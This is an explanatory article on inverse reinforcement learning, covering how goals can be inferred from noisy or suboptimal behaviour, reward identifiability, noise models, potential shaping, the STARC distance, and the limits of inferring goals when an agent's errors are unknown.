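# Inferring goals from suboptimal or noisy behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

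## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver whose routes a mapping company has logged, an animal in a laboratory, a shopper or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, researchers have a record of the behaviour and try to recover the reward function, which represents the agent's goal formally. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two fields independently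 arrived at similar mathematics.

Much of the difficulty in inferring a goal comes from the agent's mistakes. Even if an agent never erred, we could only partly infer its goal from its behaviour, since people and animals can do the same thing for different reasons. If the agent forgets, slips or holds false beliefs, its goal is harder to infer, because the result of any one action may or may not be what it wanted.

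### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal description of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. For a mouse in a maze, the *states* are the squares and the *actions* are the moves it can make. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. On a wet floor, for example, a step north may carry the mouse north nine times in ten and otherwise leave it where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there. The *reward function* $R$ might give 10 for eating the cheese and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese delayed by two steps is worth 8.1.

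A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at this junction, left 80% of the time and right 20%". The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

so a run in which the mouse eats once, after two steps, has a return of 8.1. Averaging over all the runs that a policy can produce gives its expected return $J(\pi)$, and ranking every policy by expected return gives the *policy order*.

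The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For example, it could be the mouse's expected return if it turns left now and then follows its usual policy. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the mouse takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

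The *occupancy measure* is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action,

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

A mouse that paces up and down one corridor has nearly all its occupancy there. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the occupancy measure to write expected return $J(\pi)$ as the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ times $R(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. The occupancies $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ depend only on the environment and the policy. The reward $R$ represents what the agent wants, but an observer of behaviour sees only the occupancies.

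The last term is *regret*, the return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. A detour that delays the cheese by two steps reduces the return from 8.1 to 6.56, a regret of 1.54. Regret also measures the damage done when an observer infers the wrong reward function and then acts on it for the agent's benefit. In that case, it is the regret of the observer's actions under the true reward function.

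### The inverse problem and the constant reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is maximising. The observer knows the environment except for its reward function, knows the agent's policy (or has a finite set of recorded runs), and assumes that the policy is optimal.

Their answer is a set. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind it: a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it prescribes has at least as high a value as any alternative,

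$$Q^\pi(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

For a fixed policy and environment, these values are linear in the rewards, so each inequality restricts the reward function to one side of a hyperplane. The reward functions that satisfy every inequality form the *feasible reward set*, and behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

If every action in every state gives the same reward, every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour. Amin and Singh add that no series of further experiments can rule this explanation out. They also point out that a procedure guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do care, since an indifferent mouse could still run straight to the cheese every time. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy and addressed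 it with a heuristic, choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the choice is based on the observer's preference, not on anything the mouse did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing as early as 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

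*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy, in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. For example, a mouse that bumps into the same wall all day is acting optimally if the reward is for bumping into that wall. So assuming that an agent is rational doesn't rule out any behaviour unless the observer also limits which rewards are plausible or makes a specific assumption about how the agent chooses.

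The second remedy can be quite effective, so the constant reward is a slightly misleading example for the field. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the example suggests reward functions are never identifiable, when in some models a constant reward does not fit every behaviour. In maximum-entropy models, for instance, the agent gains something from varying its choices. If the same actions are available everywhere, such an agent with a constant reward would choose evenly among them, so an observer who assumes this model can rule out a constant reward when the record is uneven.

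### One record, four explanations

A simpler version of the maze has a single state and three actions, A, B and C. Every action leads back to the same state, so no choice affects what the agent can do later. Over a very long record, the agent chooses A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%.

If 70% of recorded choices are A, 20% are B and 10% are C, they may come from one noisy agent that prefers A and sometimes errs. They may also come from a mixed population whose members aren't identified in the data, in which 70% always take A, 20% always take B, 10% always take C, and nobody errs. The source may instead be an agent that tends to choose what it likes least, so that C is its favourite. Or it may be a habit that serves no goal, in which case the proportions would be the same whatever rewards the actions brought.

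A longer record would fix the three percentages more exactly, and all four explanations already predict them.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Even when the observer knows how the agent chooses, some ambiguity remains because several reward functions fit the same policy. Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. The first is harmless because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes no optimal choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second kind arises because different goals can produce the same behaviour in one environment. If the cheese lies in the darkest corner of the maze, a mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that loves the dark will run the same route, and the experimenter has to move the cheese to tell them apart. Skalse and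 Abate call an ambiguity tolerable when all the reward functions still in play lead to the same result for the purpose at hand. The ambiguity about the mouse is tolerable for predicting its route tomorrow in the same maze, but not for predicting its route in a new one.

A different ambiguity arises when *the planner is unknown*. The planner is the process by which an agent turns its reward function into a policy, errors included. The observer's assumption about it is the *behavioural model*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a pair of planner and reward function. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if the planner, applied to that reward function, yields the observed policy. They prove that without further assumptions, the observed policy leaves the reward function entirely unconstrained.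 In the 70/20/10 record, the noisy agent that prefers A and the agent that tends to choose what it likes least have different planners and different reward functions, but the same policy. Moving the cheese need not help, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann stress, this ambiguity can persist however many environments the observer tries.

The observed behaviour may also come from *more than one policy*. The textbook set-up assumes a single policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines the data as independent draws from the occupancy measure of a single expert policy. Actual logs often combine data from many customers, or from one driver on working days and on holidays. Data from a single agent can look the same way if the agent knows something that the observer does not. Rawat and Rust note that an optimal agent in a Markov decision process generally has no reason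 to randomise, and that economists therefore attribute apparent randomness to facts that the agent sees and the observer misses. For example, a commuter who cycles on dry days and takes the train on wet ones seems to choose at random if the observer has not recorded the weather.

In machine learning's standard maximum-entropy account, unlike the economists' reading, the agent randomises on purpose. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them. This ambiguity doesn't affect the inferred goal, because both accounts attach the same reward function to the same behaviour. The four readings of the 70/20/10 record, however, explain the same behaviour with different goals.

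### Random and systematic error

Most methods allow for mistakes by adding noise. They commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Mistakes are then random, and serious ones are rarer than slight ones, so the best action is still the most frequent over many trials. For example, if a mouse sometimes takes the wrong turn at a junction, the turn it takes most often in the long run will show which way it meant to go.

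Systematic errors recur in the same direction under the same circumstances, so they don't average out over more observations. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese at night and the mouse, which has no way of knowing, goes to the old spot every morning. An observer who assumes the mouse knows where the cheese is will conclude that it likes an empty corner, and will become more confident of this each morning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats deviations as noise counts each cigarette as evidence of a preference for smoking. It may predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Armstrong and Mindermann's list of systematic errors also includes time inconsistency, loss aversion,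 forgetfulness and short-sighted planning.

Whether an action is an error depends on the goal, so an observer cannot identify the errors first and then infer the goal. In the 70/20/10 record, the choices of B are errors if one noisy agent made them, but not if they came from people who like B.

### Imitating an agent and learning what it wants

How much of this matters depends on why someone wants the reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give two reasons. One is to learn the rewards for their own sake, as when eliciting a person's preferences, and the other is to learn a skill from an expert.

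A learner can acquire an expert's skill without recovering the expert's true goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function. This is possible because, by the formula for expected return, two policies with the same occupancies earn the same return under every reward function, including the unknown one. A learner that matches the expert's occupancies also reproduces the expert's mistakes.

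Copying an agent's behaviour fails when circumstances change, or when the aim is to help the agent rather than resemble it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues, who wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars, one of the highest in the world. The tax had hardly varied, so past purchases gave almost no direct evidence of what people would buy under a lower one. The economists had to estimate buyers' preferences, then compute what people with those preferences would do at other tax rates. Helping the smoker is an example of the second case, because it requires knowing that the smoker wants to stop, and a good imitation of the smoker would just buy cigarettes.

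A program that draws A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% reproduces the choice frequencies in the three-action record, whichever explanation is true. But an assistant that must pick one action on the agent's behalf needs to know which explanation is true, because A is the best pick for a noisy agent that prefers A and the worst for an agent that tends to choose what it likes least.

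## What does noisy behaviour reveal when the noise is known?

An observer who knows how an agent makes mistakes can learn about its goals from them. Suppose a mouse takes the wrong turn quite often at the junction near its nest and hardly ever at the junction near the cat. If the observer knows how much less often the mouse makes an error when the harm is greater, these frequencies show how much worse a wrong turn is for the mouse near the cat. A mouse that always turned the right way would not provide this evidence.

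To draw conclusions like this, the observer needs a behavioural model that gives the probability of every action under any reward function. According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy.

### Three models of choice

The *optimality* model allows only the best actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

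If several actions tie for best, an optimal agent may choose among them in any proportion, so the observer learns nothing from the proportions. Under this model, the record of 70% A, 20% B and 10% C implies that the agent is indifferent between the three actions, because an optimal agent that preferred A would never take B or C.

*Boltzmann rationality* gives every action some chance and better actions a higher one:

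$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The formula uses optimal values, so the agent in effect rates each action as though all its later choices will be optimal, but it may then choose a suboptimal action.

In the *maximal causal entropy* model, which Ziebart developed in 2010, the agent earns a bonus for varying its choices, measured by the entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for one that tosses a fair coin between two actions. The agent maximises

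$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a *soft value* in place of the optimal value:

$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right].$$

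The two noisy models can make different predictions when some actions leave more options open than others. Suppose a mouse can go through a left-hand door into a room with one exit or through a right-hand door into a room with two, and all three exits lead equally quickly to the same cheese. A Boltzmann-rational mouse chooses each door half the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra exit adds $0.9 \times \ln 2 = 0.62$ to the soft value of the right-hand door, and a mouse that follows the causal entropy model chooses that door 65% of the time. It would still choose the right-hand door more often if the left-hand route were slightly better, so the action it takes most often need not be the best one.

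Skalse and Abate defend this property. Someone who knows that they make mistakes has reason to avoid plans that work only if they make none, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a route that is slightly faster if every connection works but much slower if one fails.

### From frequencies to values

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probabilities of two actions in the same state have the same denominator. It cancels when we divide one by the other, leaving

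$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big]\Big).$$

Taking logarithms gives the gap in value:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The same equation holds for soft values in the causal entropy model. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) trace the step to the economists Hotz and Miller, who used it in 1993 to estimate preferences without repeatedly solving the agent's planning problem.

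In the three-action record, every action leads back to the same state, so a gap in value is a gap in reward. With $\beta = 1$, A is worth $\ln(0.7/0.2) = \ln 3.5 = 1.25$ more than B, and $\ln 7 = 1.95$ more than C. With $\beta = 2$, the same frequencies imply gaps of only 0.63 and 0.97. The frequencies determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap, so a careful agent with little at stake can behave identically to a careless agent with a lot at stake. Researchers usually choose the scale by convention. Van der Laan and colleagues, for instance, set the entropy weight to 1 and express all rewards in the resulting units.

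Some conclusions hold whatever $\beta$ is. The gap between A and C is always 1.55 times the gap between A and B, so taking B every time gives the agent the same reward, on average, as taking A 36% of the time and C the other 64%. The observer can therefore correctly rank the three actions and every mixture of them, even when assuming the wrong $\beta$.

### Computing an estimate from a finite record

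In a large maze, the record may contain a single choice at one junction and none at another, which is too little data to estimate the ratio of choice frequencies reliably. Practical methods so have to combine evidence from different states.

Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. The observer describes each state by a few features (for a stretch of road, perhaps its length and whether it has a toll) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Many probability distributions over runs would produce the same average feature totals as the record. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond those totals. In an environment without chance, the probability of a run is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

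1. Average the feature totals over the recorded runs.
2. Start from arbitrary weights and work backwards from the end of a run to find the probability of each action under those weights.
3. Follow these probabilities forwards from the starting states to predict how often the agent visits each state, and hence how much of each feature it collects.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the agent collected more of than predicted, lower the weight of any that it collected less of, and return to step 2 until the totals match.

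For the three-action record, we can treat each action as its own feature. With all weights at zero, the predicted frequency of each action is 33%. The actual frequency of A is 0.37 higher, so its weight goes up by 0.37, while B's goes down by 0.13 and C's by 0.23. The new weights predict frequencies of 46%, 28% and 25%, which are closer to the record. After enough rounds, the weights settle at 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, so A's weight is again 1.25 above B's and 1.95 above C's. The weights average zero only because they all started at zero. If they had all started at 5, they would have finished 5 higher and matched the record equally well.

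When outcomes are random, the 2008 method gives lucky runs too much weight, because it weights each run by the probability of its outcomes times the exponential of its reward. Suppose a safe action always brings a reward of 1, and a gamble brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. The safe action has weight $e^1 = 2.72$ and the gamble has weight $0.5\,e^0 + 0.5\,e^2 = 4.19$, so the method predicts that the agent gambles 61% of the time, even though both options are worth 1 on average. The causal entropy model evaluates an action before its outcome is known, so it predicts 50%. Kang also warns against equating the run-weighting model with the dynamic one. According to van der Laan and colleagues, the standard approach now is to look for the reward function that makes the observed actions most likely, with the soft-value equation linking the agent's values to that reward function.

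Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, from 2007, produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best fit. The observer starts with a *prior*, which is how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood of the recorded behaviour under a given reward function is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the recorded choices. The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to total one, which gives the *posterior*.

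There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so the algorithm takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to one reward, works out the optimal values under the changed reward function, and compares the posterior probabilities before and after. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts one that lowers it with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the reward functions along the way serves as an estimate.

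Suppose the observer sees A chosen seven times, B twice and C once, and assumes $\beta = 1$. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C make this record 18 times as likely as equal rewards do. An observer who initially thought equal rewards were nine times as plausible as 2, 1 and 0 would now favour 2, 1 and 0 by about two to one. After a hundred choices in the same proportions, the factor of 18 grows to more than four trillion, and the prior hardly matters. But rewards of 7, 6 and 5 fit any record exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0, so the observer's preference between those two sets depends only on the prior, however long the record.

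Both methods take a lot of computation because they solve the agent's planning problem again for each candidate reward function. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in one pass of the basic solution procedure is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or about four million for a maze with a thousand squares and four moves. Even so, one project they describe used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

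### What unlimited data leave open

Log-probability ratios compare actions within one state, and an action's value includes everything that follows from it. According to Kang, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but it doesn't directly show how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what comes later.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes this ambiguity exactly. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replace the reward function with

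$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the mouse walks from the start through a middle square to the cheese, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 10 on the middle square and zero at both ends. The first step gains $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. The second step loses 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the total change is zero. On longer routes the potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

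Shaping doesn't change a noisy agent's behaviour either, including how often it makes each mistake. It lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which cancels out of the exponential formula.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out that, with $\alpha = 1$, one reward function that always fits a causal entropy agent is the logarithm of its own policy, $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Under this reward function, every state has a soft value of zero, so the agent appears to care only about its present move. An observer could describe a traveller who changes trains at a dull junction on the way to the coast as someone who just likes changing trains there. No number of recorded journeys on that network would refute this absurd description. It also does little harm as long as the network stays the same, because the difference in value between any two policies is the same under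 this reward function as under the true one, as van der Laan and colleagues prove.

Rewards that depend on where an action leads create a further ambiguity. On the wet floor, where a step north succeeds nine times in ten, a mouse expects 0.9 from the step whether it gets 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, or 0 for arriving and 9 for slipping. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It moves reward between an action's possible successor states without changing the expected reward under the environment's transition probabilities. It can also change the reward for impossible transitions by any amount. Cao and colleagues did not encounter this ambiguity because their reward functions depend only on the state and the action.

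### Why a noisy agent reveals more than a perfect one

Shaping and redistribution can change the rewards for individual transitions, but they preserve the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves it. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 26) that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

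They prove that both a Boltzmann-rational policy (Theorem 45) and a causal entropy policy (Theorem 46) determine the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. With unlimited data and the right model of the noise, any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour therefore ranks all policies in that environment the same way the agent's true reward function does.

An optimal policy leaves much more open (Theorem 47). Even if the observer knows every optimal action in every state, the observer may give each state an arbitrary value $\psi(s)$ and fill in any rewards that satisfy

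$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others. The non-optimal actions have to fall short, but by any amount. Proposition 49 draws the consequence: unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are always two reward functions with the same optimal actions and different policy orders.

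Consider a state with three actions, A, B and C, where A is the best. A perfect agent takes A every time, so its behaviour doesn't show whether B is nearly as good as A or worse than C. If a noisy agent takes B twice as often as C, we can infer that B is better than C and, for a known $\beta$, by how much. The noisy agent's mistakes are informative because the frequency of each one depends on how much worse it is than the best action.

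In exceptional cases, optimal behaviour does reveal the full order. If an optimal agent is indifferent between A and B and never takes C, then A and B tie and C comes last. If it takes every action in every state, all policies must be equally good. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal. An optimal agent can also reveal less than Theorem 47 allows, for example by always taking A when B is equally good. The observer then can't even recover the full set of optimal policies (Theorem 51).

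These results concern unlimited data. With a finite record, how much an observer can learn depends heavily on how noisy the agent is. If the reward gaps stay at 1.25 and 1.95 but $\beta$ rises from 1 to 10, the agent takes B about once for every 276,000 times it takes A, and C about once for every 282 million. In principle, an observer could still learn the full policy order from these mistakes, but few could watch long enough to see them. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the agent takes all three actions almost equally often, and the observer needs a very long record to tell the small differences from chance.

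### How far apart are two reward functions?

Checking whether two reward functions order policies the same way gives only a yes or no, but an observer with an imperfect estimate will want to know how bad the estimate is. Comparing the rewards number by number is misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a lot without changing the policy order. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are very close, yet they make opposite behaviour optimal.

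Skalse and Abate's remedy is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. Their usual version works in three stages. It first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, by replacing each reward function $R$ with the smallest one, $c(R)$, that differs from it only in those ways. "Smallest" means that the sum of the squared rewards is as low as possible. It then divides $c(R)$ by its length, which removes differences of scale, and finally takes half the straight-line distance between the results:

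$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

(If all policies earn the same under a reward function, $c(R)$ is zero and the division is skipped.) The distance is 0 when the two policy orders agree and 1, its maximum, when one is the reverse of the other.

With a single state, the first stage amounts to subtracting the average reward. Suppose the true rewards are those from the three-action record, and an observer who knows only that A is best guesses 1 for A and 0 for B and C. This guess is 0.18 away from the true rewards. A guess that swaps the true rewards of B and C is 0.35 away, and one that reverses the sign of all three is 1 away.

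STARC is useful because it limits regret in the worst case. Suppose the observer, relying on $R_2$, moves from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ ranks at least as high. The loss under the true reward function $R_1$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound as well: when the distance is large, some move of this kind really does cause a large loss. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. But the bounds, like the distance itself, hold only for particular transition probabilities and a particular discount factor.

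### When the environment changes

If the observer has the right noise model, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour are at a distance of zero from one another in the original environment, so it matters little which one the observer picks there. In a different environment, the same reward functions can lead to completely different behaviour.

Redistribution is the problem when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the mouse on the wet floor can step north or wait, waiting brings no reward, and the two squares are otherwise alike. One candidate reward function gives 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, and a second gives −19 for arriving and 180 for slipping. If steps succeed 90% of the time, the expected reward for a step is 0.9 under both. If the floor dries slightly and steps succeed 91% of the time, the expected reward is 0.91 under the first and −1.09 under the second, so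 a mouse with the first reward function still steps north, while a mouse with the second waits.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can always happen. Their Theorem 52 applies to any behavioural model that redistribution does not affect, including all three standard ones. If the transition probabilities change at all, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour have different optimal policies from each other in the new environment. By Theorem 53, whatever the observed behaviour was, some pairs of reward functions that fit it have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment. This is true even if the transition probabilities change only slightly and in only one state.

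Their example is a grid with slippery squares, where a move goes straight ahead or to either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for any move with a rightward component, while another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, an attempt to go right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, so agents with either goal behave identically. If the agent stops slipping and always moves straight, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

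A change in the discount factor causes similar trouble through shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or pass through a middle state first, and the inferred reward function contains a potential of 1,000 on the middle state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the detour gains 900 and then loses 1,000 one step later, which is discounted to 900, so the total is zero. With the same reward function and $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is discounted to 950 and the total is −50. A detour that is 10 better than the direct route under the true reward function now seems 40 worse. Theorems 54 and 55 show that the failure is again general and as large as STARC allows, except in environments where the agent's actions never affect the next state.

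Engineers could easily run into this problem because, as Skalse and Abate note, they tend to choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily. They also can't estimate the agent's discount factor from its choices alone. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known because identifying it requires further assumptions or other information.

These theorems describe the worst case, and a reward like 180 for slipping would be rare in mice. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer may do much better by considering only simple reward functions, provided that the true reward function is also likely to be simple and the behavioural model is reliable within this smaller set. The improvement would then come from assuming simplicity, not from the observed behaviour. Watching the agent in several environments can also rule out some candidate reward functions.

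### The same problem in econometrics

Economists reached the central result earlier. Kang cites Rust's 1994 work on what choices can identify. Kang also credits Magnac and Thesmar with a 2002 proof that, for given transitions and discounting, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential that depends on the state, which is essentially potential shaping.

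Economists usually remedy this by choosing an *anchor action* in every state and fixing its reward in advance, typically at zero. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model specifies its payoff. Log-probability ratios give the value of every other action relative to the anchor. When the anchor's reward is zero, its value comes entirely from the future, which yields an equation with exactly one solution for the value of each state. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's value gives that action's reward. In the three-action record, with C as the anchor, the rewards are 1.95, 0.69 and 0.

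Kang stresses that the anchor fixes the level of the reward function without restricting the preferences it can represent. But whether the anchor's reward really is zero in every state matters for predictions about a new environment. If the economist chose zero only for convenience, the inferred reward function may differ from the true one by a shaping term that contains the old transition probabilities, so predictions under new probabilities can be wrong.

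Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the potential instead of assuming it. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from those of a learner that imitates the expert. The classifier's score has one component for the reward and another for the potential, in the hope that the reward component will carry over to new environments. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and the transitions are deterministic, the score equals $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer could have estimated from the choice frequencies. Splitting that score into a reward and a potential removes the shaping ambiguity only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training has reached its exact optimum.

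## Can goals be inferred when the agent's errors are unknown?

An agent's mistakes show how much it values things only if the observer knows how its choices depend on value. Nobody fully knows this for a person, or even a mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that far too many combinations of goal and errors explain the same behaviour perfectly for an observer to infer both from behaviour alone. They also argue that choosing the simplest combination would not help.

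In the easiest case for the observer, it knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, so watching the agent would teach it nothing more. Its only remaining task is to split the agent's policy into what the agent wants and how well the agent pursues it.

### Planners and reward functions

In their set-up, a reward function $R$ gives each pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1, and a policy $\pi$ names one action for each state. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy if

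$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An agent repeatedly chooses among actions A, B and C, and always takes A. A rational planner would do this if the rewards for A, B and C were 1, 0.5 and 0. A perverse planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, would do the same if the rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1. Both combinations of planner and rewards fit the behaviour, although the agent likes A best in the first and least in the second.

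Their Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof only needs a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, a planner that always returns "always A" is compatible with an agent that loves A, hates A or doesn't care. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. It rules out only planners that would never return "always A" under any reward function, such as one that always takes B. Observing the agent in more environments need not help, because a planner can return whatever the agent does there too.

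The same gap appears if the observer uses probabilities. The likelihood of a policy under a reward function is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The probability of a behaviour given the rewards is undefined without $P(p)$, the observer's prior probability for each planner. Suppose the observer considers only the rational planner and the perverse one. If it gives each a probability of 50%, "always A" is equally likely under rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and under rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If it gives the rational planner 99%, "always A" is 99 times as likely under rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Seeing the agent choose A another thousand times would not change either ratio.

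Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. Behaviour is a fact, but calling part of it a mistake means applying a standard to it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further by questioning inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that a person has a reward function to find. An observer who is unsure which reward function a person has may still be wrong to assume that there is one.

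### How much can a wrong guess cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show the limits of acting cautiously when an assistant can't find out what an agent wants. Acting cautiously here means behaving in a way that turns out tolerably well under every reward function. The 2017 paper considers an agent that sees its rewards through a faulty sensor, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. If the robot knows nothing about the fault, a high reading is no evidence of a high reward. Similarly, if an observer knows nothing about an agent's planner, the agent's choice of A is no evidence that A is good for it.

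The proof matches every reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the assistant must choose ten times on the agent's behalf. The rewards for A, B and C may be 1, 0.5 and 0, or they may be 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent's behaviour fits both. Each choice earns a total of 1 across the two reward functions, so any ten choices earn a total of 10. The best possible return is 10 under each reward function, or 20 across both. The assistant's two regrets therefore add up to 10, and at least one of them must be 5 or more. Since no policy could have a regret above 10, every policy risks at least half of the maximum:

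$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

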